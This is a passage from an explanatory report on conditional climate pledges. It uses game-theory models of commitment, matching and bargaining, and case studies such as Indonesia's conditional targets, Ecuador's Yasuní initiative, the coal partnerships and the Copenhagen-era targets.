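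Threats to withhold money are easier to believe. If Brenland's neighbours have offered it 0.30 per unit and it makes no cut, they save money by not paying. Brenland has more reason to doubt the promise to pay, because once it has made the cut, its neighbours would be better off keeping the 0.30.

### Two outcomes that fit the same words

Suppose Arvenia and a neighbour each pledge, "We will cut by 20 per cent, or by 30 per cent if you do the same." Both can keep their word by cutting 20 per cent, because neither has then met the other's condition, or by cutting 30 per cent, because both have. The pledges do not determine which will happen. If each government waits for the other to move, both will stay at 20 per cent.

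Arvenia's original pledge has this problem too. It promised the larger cut once other countries had written 30 per cent into law. If those countries' parliaments are waiting for Arvenia to legislate first, the deadline can pass without anyone acting, even though all of them would have preferred 30 per cent.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out the same ambiguity in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where two players who promise to match each other keep their promises whether both cooperate or both betray. Some pairs of promises cannot both be kept. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both. Two governments that each vowed to cut 5 points more than the other could not both keep their vows either.

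Their solution is to make each promise depend on what the other party has promised, rather than on what it does. They illustrate this with a divorcing couple, each of whom can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Because the lawyers know each other's type, the choice of lawyers determines the outcome. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for both spouses.

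A climate pledge might read "30 per cent if your published pledge contains this same clause, and 20 per cent if it does not." If two countries published this pledge, anyone could compare the texts that day and see that both owed 30 per cent, so neither country would have to wait for the other. If both pledges used escape clauses instead, the wording would still allow both countries to end up at 30 per cent or both at 20, but they would stay at 30 if neither acted.

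### How much binding promises could achieve

Kalai and colleagues then proved that for any game in which two players each have a limited number of moves, there is a menu of conditional promises that can make almost any outcome stable, including a lottery between several outcomes. The only requirement is that each player gets at least what it could secure if the other were trying to hurt it. Players remain free to make no promise. The result extends to larger groups, provided that the players who punish a deviation can coordinate how they do it.

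In the five-country example, the worst Arvenia's neighbours can do to it is cut nothing, in which case Arvenia also cuts nothing and gets 0. It can therefore be stable for all five countries to cut the full 10 units, for Arvenia to free-ride while the others cut, or for nobody to cut. The theorem shows that voluntary promises can support full cooperation without a world government to impose it, but not that countries will choose the promises that lead there. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale takes place only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that the two would usually do so if they could talk beforehand.

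The assumptions are demanding. Every promise must be visible to the other players and take effect automatically, and all the players must know what each outcome is worth to everyone. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether real commitment devices come close to meeting these conditions. If Arvenia could quietly drop its promise after its neighbours had cut, it would again face the payoffs in the first table, where cutting nothing is always better.

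Later work relaxed the assumption about information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers games in which each party knows something the others don't. Conditional promises can then achieve only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. This might rule out a deal that concedes little to Brenland if Brenland can fake reluctance. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds promises to disclose private information if the other side meets a condition, and proves that under certain conditions these can restore full efficiency. That paper concerns computer agents that can inspect one another, which governments cannot do.

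### Matching other countries' cuts

Countries can also link their cuts without agreeing on a common number. In a matching scheme, each country first announces a matching rate, which is the amount it will cut for every unit another country cuts. Each then decides how much to cut on its own initiative. Suppose all five countries announce a rate of one half. If Arvenia cuts one unit, its four neighbours add half a unit each, for a total of three units. The cut costs Arvenia 1 and the total is worth 1.2 to it, so it gains 0.2. In this example, any rate above 0.375 makes Arvenia's cut profitable.

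A single country could not do this alone. If Arvenia were the only country offering to match, it would have to cut more than 1.5 units for each unit a neighbour cut before the neighbour gained anything. Even at a rate of 1.5, Arvenia would spend 1.5 on cuts and get only 1.0 in benefits.

Matching can work in theory. Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, showed that identical actors with perfect information would provide an efficient amount of a public good without coercion if they could offer to match each other's contributions. An amount is efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off.

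Guttman's result does not explain why a selfish country would offer to match at all. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, explain this with two countries that both contribute to a shared good. If neither matches, a country that wants one more unit has to pay the whole cost. If it matches its partner's contributions at a rate of one half, each unit from the partner brings 1.5 units in total and costs the matching country only 0.5, or a third of the price per unit. Each country therefore raises its matching rate until a unit costs it the same whether it pays directly or through its partner. At that point the two rates multiply to 1, and the total contribution is efficient. Each country also pays in proportion to how much it values an extra unit, so the scheme does not require equal sacrifices.

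The same economists, Boadway, Song and Tremblay, later applied the idea to emissions in *The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit* (2009). They found that matching leads to an efficient level of emissions for any number of countries, even if their costs and benefits differ. If the countries can also trade emission quotas afterwards, the cuts take place where they are cheapest.

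All these results assume that countries will match each other's cuts as promised. Once its neighbours have cut, a country saves money by not matching them, and if they expect this, they have no reason to cut. Boadway and colleagues assume that countries can commit to matching, and call how they could do so an open question. They mention proposals by other economists under which countries would pay a deposit to a neutral institution and get it back only if they kept their promises. In the five-country example, a deposit of more than 0.6 per promised unit would remove the temptation to cheat, but the countries would first have to agree to pay it.

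### When only one country can commit

Some governments can bind themselves better than others, for example because their courts enforce climate laws. Boadway and colleagues therefore examined what happens if only one of the two countries, here called the leader, can make a binding promise. The result is less attractive than full matching, as a numerical version of their model shows. In this version, each country has an income of 12, and its welfare is the money it keeps multiplied by the total amount of the shared good, so it wants some of both.

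| Arrangement | Leader pays | Follower pays | Total | Leader's welfare | Follower's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Both match one for one | 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| Only the leader matches | 3 | 6 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| Threshold offer, leader pays nothing if refused | 3 | 9 | 12 | 108 | 36 |
| Threshold offer, "no promises" outcome if refused | 5.3 | 6.7 | 12 | 80 | 64 |

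When only the leader matches, it chooses a rate of one half and contributes nothing beyond the match. The follower then contributes 6 instead of 4 and the leader 3 instead of 4, which leaves the follower worse off than if nobody had promised anything. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) reports the same harm to the country that receives the matching offer, and shows that an additional commitment device can prevent it. A government might therefore have good reason to be wary of a neighbour's offer to match its efforts.

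### Threshold offers and assurance contracts

The last two rows of the table show threshold offers. The leader promises a fixed contribution if the follower contributes at least a stated amount, and says what it will do if the follower refuses. The total is 12 in both rows, which is efficient, but the two fallbacks divide the gain very differently. If the leader can commit to contributing nothing after a refusal, the follower's best alternative is to provide 6 units alone, for a welfare of 36. The leader can then demand 9 units from the follower and contribute only 3. If a refusal would instead return both countries to the outcome without promises, the follower would have a welfare of 64 after refusing, so the leader has to offer much better terms.

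The leader would be better off not carrying out either part of its offer. If the follower refuses and contributes only 6, the leader's welfare is 81 if it contributes 3, but only 72 if it carries out its threat to contribute nothing. If the follower accepts and contributes 9, the leader would do slightly better by contributing 1.5 than the 3 it promised. A follower that understood this would not believe the threat or the promise.

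In an assurance contract, several parties make threshold promises to one another. Each agrees to contribute if enough others sign, and owes nothing if they don't. If the five countries sign a contract that takes effect only when all five have joined, signing can never hurt Arvenia, and Arvenia gains 1.0 per unit if its signature is the last one needed. But any one country can then block the agreement. With a threshold of four, the agreement can survive one refusal, but each country would like to be the one that stays out and gets 1.6. The rule that brought the Paris Agreement into force, with its two thresholds of 55, works like an assurance contract, although joining did not commit a government to any particular cut.

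Thresholds work best for goods that are worthless unless complete. Boadway and colleagues compare their threshold offer to earlier models, including one by Bagnoli and Lipman from 1989, in which a public good is built only if contributions cover its cost. In many of those models, contributors give exactly the required total, and some laboratory experiments support this. A refusal to pay for half a bridge is credible because half a bridge is worthless. Half of an emissions cut still has value, so the threshold in a climate agreement exists only because governments wrote it down. If they fall short of it, they will be tempted to lower it and go ahead with fewer members.

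### What makes followers respond to a leader

In *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018) tested whether a leader's conditional promise would get others to contribute more. One leader and three followers contributed to a public good in a laboratory game. The promise could raise contributions if it was credible and if carrying it out substantially affected the followers' welfare. But each of these factors had a significant effect only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains.

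In the five-country example, whether a conditional offer works depends on its size. Suppose Arvenia offers to cut one unit if all four neighbours cut one each. A neighbour that accepts gains 1.0. If it refuses while the other three still cut, Arvenia withholds its unit, but the neighbour gains 1.2, so it refuses. If Arvenia offers to cut two units instead, a neighbour that accepts gains 1.4, more than the 1.2 from refusing. Arvenia itself gains 0.4 if all four accept. It would gain 1.6 if it broke its promise after they had cut, so the neighbours also need a reason to trust it.

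The finding about unequal gains is harder to explain if followers care only about their own payoffs. It also casts doubt on the threshold offer in the table that leaves the leader with 108 and the follower with 36. In theory the follower accepts, because it could do no better by refusing. But people often reject bargains they consider unfair, and a government would also have to defend such a bargain to its voters. A leader that wants others to respond may therefore have to give up some of the gain the theory allows it.

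### Bargaining over pledges without conditions

In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2018) modelled negotiations in which countries do not make their cuts conditional on those of others. Each country proposes only its own contribution, and then all countries accept or reject the whole set. If any country rejects it, they start again after a delay.

Suppose the five countries expect each other to pledge one unit, which would give each of them a gain of 1.0, and that waiting for another round would reduce that gain by 5 per cent. If Arvenia cuts its pledge to 0.9, each neighbour's gain falls to 0.96, still more than the 0.95 it would get by rejecting the deal and waiting. The neighbours accept, and Arvenia's own gain rises by 0.06. The other countries can do the same, and Harstad shows that if everyone knows how patient the others are, the only stable set of pledges is the one in which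 each country does what it would have done alone.

Uncertainty about patience helps, because a country that trims its pledge then risks rejection by the others, so it gives some weight to their gains. Harstad finds that, for typical patterns of uncertainty, a country gives another country's gains less than half the weight it gives its own, and almost none if there is little uncertainty. In the five-country example, Arvenia would cut only if that weight were above 0.375, because each unit it cuts leaves Arvenia 0.6 worse off and its neighbours 1.6 better off in total. A later version, *Pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad 2023), adds that the weights fall when the shocks to different countries' patience tend to coincide.

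When countries are free to stay out, more of them join an agreement with shallow pledges because it requires little of them. In Harstad's model, this can raise total contributions and welfare above what a smaller group would achieve by bargaining for deeper cuts. The deeper agreement is better if enough countries would join it anyway, or if few others are left to attract. Harstad uses this to explain why governments chose Kyoto's method in the 1990s, when few countries outside the rich world could be expected to contribute much, and switched to pledge-and-review after large emerging economies had become important. Since Harstad built the model with those events in mind, its fit with them is only weak evidence that it is right.

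The model also covers pledges that nobody can enforce and that countries keep only for fear that others will retaliate. Shallow pledges are easier to sustain in this case because countries gain less by breaking them. In the five-country example, breaking a pledge of 2 units saves a country 1.2, while breaking a pledge of 10 units saves it 6.

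## Climate pledges conditional on finance

In the five-country example, Brenland's neighbours gained by paying it to cut its emissions. Most developing countries have written a similar offer into their NDCs. Typically, a government sets a lower target that it will meet with its own resources and a higher one that depends on foreign money, technology or training. Some make their whole plan depend on such support.

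### Indonesia's two targets

According to Devpolicy's *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019), Indonesia originally promised to keep its 2030 emissions 29 per cent below "business as usual" without outside help, and up to 41 per cent below with it. Business as usual is the government's forecast of emissions without climate policies, about 2.87 billion tonnes in 2030. In 2022 the government raised the two targets to 31.89 and 43.2 per cent.

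| Indonesia in 2030 | Cut from business as usual | Emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| No climate policies | 0 | 2.87 |
| Without foreign support | 31.89% | 1.95 |
| With foreign support | 43.2% | 1.63 |

Indonesia has offered to cut its emissions by a further 0.32 billion tonnes a year, from 1.95 to 1.63 billion, if it receives international finance, technology and capacity building. It did not specify how much support would be enough. In 2021 it told the UNFCCC that carrying out its plan up to 2030 would cost roughly $280 billion. A donor would also want to know how much of that sum would pay for the further cut.

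Without support, Indonesia is still committed to its 31.89 per cent target, but it is unclear what support would raise that commitment. If donors provided $5 billion, Indonesia could be committed to the full 43.2 per cent, something in between, or nothing extra, and nobody is responsible for deciding which.

Another difficulty is that the forecast may be too high. If the economy grew more slowly than the government expected, emissions without climate policies might have been only 2.5 billion tonnes, and getting down to 1.63 billion would take a cut of 35 per cent instead of 43. Slower growth would then have produced part of the "conditional" cut, and a donor who paid for all of it would have paid too much.

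### How many countries set conditions

Pauw, Castro and colleagues, in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (2020), analysed all 168 NDCs submitted by June 2019. They found that 136 countries, about four in five, made their plans at least partly conditional on support. The most common request was for capacity building (help with skills and institutions), which appeared in 113 plans. Money for cutting emissions appeared in 110, technology in 109 and money for adapting to a warmer climate in 79. The least developed countries and small island states were more likely than others to set conditions.

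Pauw and colleagues also found that countries often defined their conditions poorly and that their cost estimates varied widely. Eighteen plans put the cost of cutting emissions below $1 billion, while South Africa's estimate was $1,380 billion, India's $834 billion and Ethiopia's $150 billion. These three made up 78 per cent of the total. India's economy is several times the size of South Africa's, so the two governments are unlikely to have measured the same thing.

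By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted a new round of plans, according to the COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft closing text for the Antalya talks. Conditions remain common in these plans. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covers the first 64, of which 84 per cent mention capacity building, and two thirds of the countries that mention it say they need such support to carry out their plans. Nearly half of the 64 list financial needs for protecting or using the ocean, and 46 per cent of those made conditional commitments in that area. The 64 countries produced only about 30 per cent of global emissions in 2019, and the UNFCCC warns against drawing global conclusions from their plans.

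These plans list costs of almost $2 trillion, including $1.3 trillion for cutting emissions and about $560 billion for adaptation. Most governments that gave costs expect to raise part of the money at home, so donors would not have to pay all of it.

### What the conditional parts would add

Although many countries set conditions, the conditional parts of their pledges would reduce global emissions only modestly. The estimates of their effect come from three sources. The warming figures below are from the UN Environment Programme's 2025 Emissions Gap Report (UNEP, 2025), which compared pledges with the temperature goals. The figures for 104 parties are from *The new NDCs for 2035*, published in June 2026 by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The figures for 154 countries are from the UNFCCC's October 2026 synthesis, as reported in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut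 emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

| If countries carry out their pledges | Without conditional parts | With conditional parts |
|---|---|---|
| Warming this century | up to 2.5°C | up to 2.3°C |
| Emissions cut by 2035 from 2019, pledges of 104 parties | 8–9% | 11–12% |
| Emissions cut by 2035 from 2019, pledges of 154 countries | 6% | 9% |

In both estimates for 2035, the conditional parts add about 3 percentage points to the cut in emissions. That is between a quarter and a third of the total cut these countries have offered, but only a twentieth of the 60 per cent cut that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates is needed for a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. For 2030, the Mail & Guardian reports from the 2025 edition of UNEP's report that unconditional pledges would leave emissions 12 billion tonnes above a path to 2°C. Adding the conditional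 parts would narrow that gap by about 2 billion tonnes.

UNEP's 2026 edition gives a higher estimate of warming under current pledges, 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts the cut in emissions from 2025 levels at 5 to 8 per cent by 2030, rising to the 11 to 15 per cent by 2035 mentioned above. Even if the conditional parts of the pledges accounted for the full width of those ranges, they would cut emissions by only about 1.8 billion tonnes in 2030 and 2.3 billion in 2035. With every condition met and every pledge carried out, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above UNEP's path for staying below 2°C, according to the extract in Desdemona Despair.

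Funding conditional pledges could not close the gap by itself. It could still achieve more than the estimates suggest if cheaper technology or a successful first project led a government to exceed its higher target.

### What rich countries promised and paid

In 2009, rich countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and they later extended it to 2025. They first reached it in 2022, two years late. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to OECD figures published by TradeArabia. At the COP29 talks in Baku in 2024, governments agreed on a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, as CarbonCopy reports.

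These sums are small compared with the requests. The researchers calculated in their Devpolicy article that $100 billion would cover the fully conditional plans but only about 23 per cent of the partly conditional ones, even if donors spent all of it on NDCs. The gap is especially wide for adaptation. CarbonCopy cites an estimate that developing countries need $284 billion to $339 billion a year more than they receive, or 12 to 14 times the current amount.

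The two sides also disagree about how much money has arrived. Suppose a donor lends a country $100 million at a low interest rate, which saves the country $30 million compared with a commercial loan. The OECD counts the full $100 million, but critics would count only the $30 million saving, because the country has to repay the rest. Oxfam, a development charity that uses the stricter method, estimated that support in 2022 was worth at most $35 billion, less than a third of the official $116 billion. The official total also includes private investment that public money helped to attract, and donors and recipients can disagree about how much of it would have come anyway.

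The term "climate finance" can mislead. According to Muser Press, the UNFCCC reported average worldwide flows of $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, but that figure includes household spending on electric cars and heat pumps. Most of it is unrelated to the support that developing countries asked for.

Rich countries attached their own condition to the $100 billion, promising it "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". The COP 31 Presidency repeated this wording in an earlier draft of 16 November 2026. Developing countries had made some of their cuts depend on money that itself depended on cuts. Both sides could therefore do very little and still claim to have kept their word, as could two countries that each promised a 30 per cent cut if the other did the same.

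That draft would have asked all governments to strengthen their NDCs, while recognising that developing countries' ability to do so "depends on" adequate and predictable support from developed countries. It also referred to developed countries' climate finance "obligations". Governments never adopted it. Stiell (2026), who heads the UNFCCC secretariat, confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that governments had not reached consensus on the closing decision. He added that they had at least reaffirmed the central role of grants and very cheap loans in helping particularly vulnerable countries adapt.

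### Ecuador's price for leaving oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, part of the Amazon rainforest, if other countries paid $3.6 billion over 13 years. This was half of what the government expected to earn from the oil. Ecuador estimated that burning the oil would release 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the price came to about $9 a tonne, which also covered protecting the forest and its people.

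Ecuador's offer was much clearer than most conditional NDCs. The government stated the sum it wanted, and from 2010 a trust fund run by the UN Development Programme could receive and count the payments. Donors were to get certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador drilled. It was also clear what would happen if the money did not come, because the government openly prepared to extract the oil.

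By August 2013, the fund had received only about $13 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the price. Correa ended the initiative and blamed the rest of the world. Drilling began in 2016.

Donors had several reasons to hesitate. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay into the fund, partly because he feared that other countries would also demand money for leaving their resources alone. A later Ecuadorian president could have started drilling, and a refund would not have reversed the extraction. Other producers might also have pumped more to replace the oil Ecuador left in the ground. Each donor also had an incentive to let the others pay. Ecuador had made its own contribution conditional, but it had no way to make one donor's payment depend on another's.

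In a referendum in August 2023, with no offer of foreign money, about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the area. A year later, the government had closed only a few wells. Even so, the vote supports Keohane and Oppenheimer's emphasis on domestic politics, because a campaign at home won a commitment that six years of asking donors had not.

### Partnerships to replace coal

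In the Just Energy Transition Partnerships, groups of rich countries offer a coal-dependent country a funding package for cleaner electricity. "Just" refers to protecting workers and towns that rely on coal. Unlike with Yasuní, the donors organised themselves first and announced a joint sum.

South Africa signed the first Just Energy Transition Partnership in November 2021. France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union offered $8.5 billion over three to five years, and other donors joined later. In its investment plan a year later, South Africa estimated that the transition would cost about $98 billion over five years. About 4 per cent of the original $8.5 billion was grants. The rest was loans and guarantees, which can lower the cost of a wind farm but are less useful for retraining miners, because retraining earns no income to repay a loan.

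Indonesia followed in November 2022 with a partnership worth $20 billion, half from governments and half from private banks. In return, it agreed to limit its power sector's emissions to 290 million tonnes in 2030. The 2023 investment plan lowered this limit to 250 million tonnes for plants on the public grid and estimated that the grid would need about $97 billion of investment by 2030. The plan left out the coal plants that factories, especially nickel smelters, run for their own use.

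The results were slow to appear. South Africa's state electricity company, Eskom, postponed the closure of three old coal plants until 2030 because the country had suffered years of power cuts. Early in 2025, the Indonesian president's climate envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, called the partnership a failure and complained that the promised American money had not come.

In March 2025 the United States left both partnerships. South Africa lost $56 million in grants and a possible $1 billion in commercial investment, but about $12.8 billion in pledges from other donors remained. In Indonesia, Germany replaced the United States as co-leader of the donors with Japan. The partnerships were political declarations, so leaving them carried no legal penalty.

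The American exit from the partnerships with South Africa and Indonesia shows that a finance condition also carries risks for the recipient. Closing a coal plant takes years, and the country has to start planning and borrowing long before the last payment arrives. The partnerships survived because the other donors stayed. If the United States had been the only donor, both countries would have had to pay for the transition themselves or abandon it.

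### Why poor countries ask for payment

Fairness is the most familiar argument for finance conditions. Many of the countries that set them have contributed little to warming and have other urgent uses for their money. It would be hard to justify asking Ethiopia to pay for the same cuts as Germany. Perceptions of fairness can also affect what governments promise. *Tempering and enabling ambition* (Holz, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 30 people involved in or close to the preparation of NDCs in Canada, the European Union, Kenya and South Africa. The researchers concluded that fairness between countries tended to raise ambition, while worries about who would bear the costs at home tended to lower it.

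The interviews took place in 2018, and the researchers did not choose the four cases to represent all countries. They also acknowledge that appeals to fairness can be spurious, since people who want to avoid their obligations have used such appeals to slow climate policy. A wealthy oil exporter, for example, could not make the same argument for support as a small island state, even if both count as developing countries.

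Finance conditions may also lead to cheaper emissions cuts, because a donor's money prevents more emissions where each tonne costs less to avoid. The UNFCCC found that 80 per cent of the 64 early plans include at least one of six low-cost measures with a large potential for cuts. Among these measures, countries need the most support for planting forests, reducing deforestation and building solar power. Almost all the expense of a solar plant comes at the start, and poor countries usually have to borrow at high interest rates. A donor's guarantee that lowers the rate can make the plant affordable at little cost to the donor. But if donors pay only for the cheapest cuts, the recipient will have to find the money for the expensive ones later.

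Some supporters also hope that conditions will attract funds. A published target with a price gives campaigners in rich countries a specific request to make, and helps a donor's climate ministry argue with its finance ministry. The evidence that conditions attract funds is weak. Pauw and colleagues found that 133 countries had received support for cutting emissions between 2013 and 2016, although only 110 had made their plans conditional on such finance. Upper-middle-income countries had the largest gap between requests and receipts. Donors appear to have mostly followed their own priorities rather than the conditions. However, donors had little time to adjust, because these payments largely came before or soon after the first NDCs.

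### How conditions can go wrong

If a country asks only for "adequate international support", it can always say that the support was inadequate, and donors can just as easily say that they provided enough. Many governments have a good reason for being vague, since they lack the economists and engineers needed to cost a plan. The NDC Partnership, which helps countries prepare their plans, reviewed 54 new ones in *How Countries Strengthened Their NDCs in the 2025 Cycle*. It found that nearly all had a better technical basis than before, but that thorough economic modelling was rare and only a few included a cost–benefit analysis. Donors had given substantial help with writing the plans, but much less help than countries needed with preparing investments.

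A government can gain by asking for help it does not need. Suppose a solar programme would save Brenland $50 million over its lifetime. If Brenland lists the programme as unconditional, donors have no reason to pay for it. If it lists the programme as conditional, a donor may offer $100 million for something that would have happened anyway. Brenland would be $100 million richer, and emissions would be no lower. Brenland might even delay the programme to make the request look genuine, which would raise emissions for a time.

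The Devpolicy article suggests that most countries' plans should have an unconditional core, including measures that cost nothing or save money. Under this rule, Brenland would have to list the solar programme as unconditional. But a government that cannot borrow the initial money may be unable to start a measure that would pay for itself over twenty years. Donors would have to judge whether Brenland was short of credit or only pretending to be.

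Finally, each side may wait for the other. A donor tells Brenland that it will pay once there is a detailed investment plan. Brenland replies that it cannot afford to write one without money, or that it will not put political effort into closing a coal plant until the funds are certain. Neither is necessarily being dishonest, but the result is similar to what happens when both sides only pretend to keep their pledges. The practical remedy is for donors to fund the planning separately, before the condition is met. Planning costs far less than construction, so a donor would lose little if the project came to nothing.

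### What a well-written condition contains

Arvenia, the invented country from earlier, could avoid several of these problems if it asked for $4 billion in this way:

> Arvenia will cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2035 with its own money. It will also close up to ten listed coal plants, each worth a further 1 percentage point, for $400 million each in grants. Arvenia will close each plant within three years of donors placing the full grant in a trust fund. The fund will pay Arvenia once an independent auditor has confirmed the closure, and will return the money to donors if the plant stays open. Any plant without funding by the end of 2031 will not count towards Arvenia's target.

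The price is for closing particular plants, so donors can check whether $400 million per plant is reasonable. Specifying grants avoids an argument about whether a loan counts in full. If donors provide only $2 billion, Arvenia closes five plants and its target becomes 25 per cent. Under Correa's terms, by contrast, Ecuador needed the whole $3.6 billion, so a donor who could give $100 million could not be sure the money would keep any oil in the ground.

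The trust fund protects both sides. Arvenia can see that the money exists before it closes a plant, and a new government in a donor country cannot withdraw it. Donors get their money back if the plant stays open. However, a poor country may need some of the money in advance to build replacement power, in which case the donors have to accept some risk. They could limit that risk by releasing the grant in stages, for example when construction begins and again when the new power station is running.

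Even this pledge does not prove that the ten plants would otherwise have stayed open. Arvenia could support that claim by publishing the plants' licences, fuel contracts and profits. A profitable plant with a contract until 2045 is a much better candidate for payment than one its owner already plans to close. Donors could also ask for an estimate from someone who does not gain from the sale.

Countries could adopt common standards for conditional pledges, but have not. The Devpolicy article noted that the 2018 rulebook for the Paris Agreement did not address conditionality, and expressed hope that governments would correct this when they revisited the guidance in 2024. Governments left Antalya without agreeing on that guidance.

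## Climate pledges conditional on other countries' action

The main trial of action-conditional pledges took place around the 2009 Copenhagen conference. Under the Copenhagen Accord, developed countries had until the end of January 2010 to submit emissions targets for 2020. Many submitted two: a cut they would make anyway and a deeper one they would make if others did enough. The table compares five of the offers in UNFCCC's *Appendix I* with what happened to emissions. None of those who made the five offers ever declared their conditions met.

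| Party | Without conditions | With conditions | Emissions in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | 30% below 1990 | 34% below 1990 |
| Australia | 5% below 2000 | up to 15%, or 25%, below 2000 | more than 5% below 2000 |
| Japan | none | 25% below 1990 | about 10% below 1990 |
| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% below 1990 | about 4% below 1990 |
| Canada | none | 17% below 2005, to be aligned with US law | about 9% below 2005 |

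The last column counts emissions at home and leaves out credits bought abroad. The pandemic lowered all of these figures.

### The European Union's 30 per cent

The EU had already written its 20 per cent target into law. It offered to raise the target to 30 per cent as part of a "global and comprehensive agreement" if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and developing countries contributed "adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities". The offer did not specify a figure for any other country or who would judge whether others had done enough, so that decision was left to the EU.

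The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (May 2010) called the conditions for a 30 per cent cut "clearly not met". It also found that the deeper cut had become much cheaper. The recession had reduced emissions, and the expected cost in 2020 of meeting the 20 per cent target had fallen from €70 billion to €48 billion. Reaching 30 per cent would cost €81 billion in total, only €11 billion more than the EU had expected to pay for 20 per cent when it adopted that target.

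The environmental group Bellona (2010) reported that opposition from Germany, Poland and Italy kept the EU climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, from recommending an immediate move to 30 per cent. Governments that disliked the higher target for other reasons could cite the unmet condition as grounds for rejecting it.

The EU's conditional offer of a 30 per cent target was still open, in the same words, in 2014. EU emissions were 26 per cent below 1990 levels by 2019 and 34 per cent below in 2020, according to European Environment Agency figures that include the United Kingdom and international aviation. In 2010 the Commission had expected a 30 per cent target to reduce emissions inside the EU by only 25 per cent, with foreign credits and saved-up allowances covering the rest. Before the pandemic, therefore, the EU had made the domestic cut attached to its conditional offer and had received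 nothing in return. Any government that expected this in 2010 had little reason to make concessions to secure the higher target.

### Australia's three targets

Australia made the most detailed offer of the five. It would cut emissions by 5 per cent unconditionally, and by 25 per cent if the world agreed on a deal capable of holding greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower, a level then widely associated with 2°C of warming. If an agreement fell short of that, Australia would cut by "up to 15 per cent", provided major developing economies substantially restrained their emissions and advanced economies made commitments comparable to its own.

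The economist Frank Jotzo concluded in *Yes we can …* that the middle condition, for a cut of up to 15 per cent, had been met almost at once. Countries with over 80 per cent of global emissions had announced targets or actions. The government in effect added a further condition, saying it would stay at 5 per cent until it had more clarity about what other countries had committed to and were doing.

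Australia later had an official body, the Climate Change Authority, that could advise on whether its conditions had been met but not rule on it. In February 2014 the Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) found that the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had been met, that those for 25 per cent had not, and that it was unclear whether those for 15 per cent had been. The Authority recommended a target of 19 per cent, as Oxfam Australia's *Australia must meet its fair share of global emissions reductions, says Oxfam* (2014) reported. This was 15 per cent plus a surplus carried over from the Kyoto Protocol.

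Australia had promised in the UN talks to announce by 30 April 2014 whether it would raise its target. A new government, which had won the 2013 election on a promise to abolish the country's carbon price, said it would not change the target, according to International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. The Climate Change Authority repeated its finding in a later report, but the target still did not change.

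The government could ignore the finding because the pledge did not require it to act on such a finding. The words "up to" also meant that a cut of 6 per cent would have complied with the pledge, even if everyone had agreed that the middle condition was met.

### Japan, Norway and Canada

Japan offered to cut emissions by 25 per cent if governments established a "fair and effective international framework in which all major economies participate" and agreed on ambitious targets. Japan's Ministry of the Environment justified such a condition on the grounds that Japan's efforts alone could not halt climate change, however ambitious its target. The offer included no smaller cut that Japan would make if the conditions were not met.

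Japan dropped its conditional offer for domestic reasons before anyone had to decide whether the conditions had been met. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it shut down its nuclear reactors, which had been central to its climate plans. UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2014) lists a new target of 3.8 per cent below 2005 levels, which was slightly above Japan's 1990 emissions. The government described the target as provisional until it had settled its energy policy.

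New Zealand also had no unconditional target at first. It offered to cut emissions by 10 to 20 per cent from 1990 levels on five conditions, including rules on forests and access to a carbon market. By 2014 it had added an unconditional target of 5 per cent while keeping its conditional offer.

Norway promised to raise its target from a 30 to a 40 per cent cut in emissions if the major emitters agreed on cuts in line with limiting warming to 2°C. Unlike a condition requiring "comparable" cuts, this one could be roughly tested by adding up the pledges and estimating the resulting warming. Jotzo reported typical estimates of 2.4 to 3.5°C, which depended heavily on assumptions about what countries would do after 2020. By those estimates the condition was not met, and Norway kept its target at 30 per cent. Its domestic emissions barely fell, but it had told the UN that its target assumed mechanisms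 like those of the Kyoto Protocol, which let countries count reductions they pay for abroad.

Canada pledged to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels and to adjust that target to match whatever the United States finally wrote into law. This committed Canada to follow a stronger American target, but also let it weaken its own if the American one was lower. Nobody could have disputed whether the condition had been met, because it depended on a law being enacted. The United States had provisionally offered a cut "in the range of 17%", in line with a climate bill that Congress was expected to pass. The Senate dropped the bill in 2010, so the American target that Canada had promised to match never became law. Canada formally kept its 17 per cent target and achieved about half of the pledged cut.

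### Why nobody could settle what "comparable" meant

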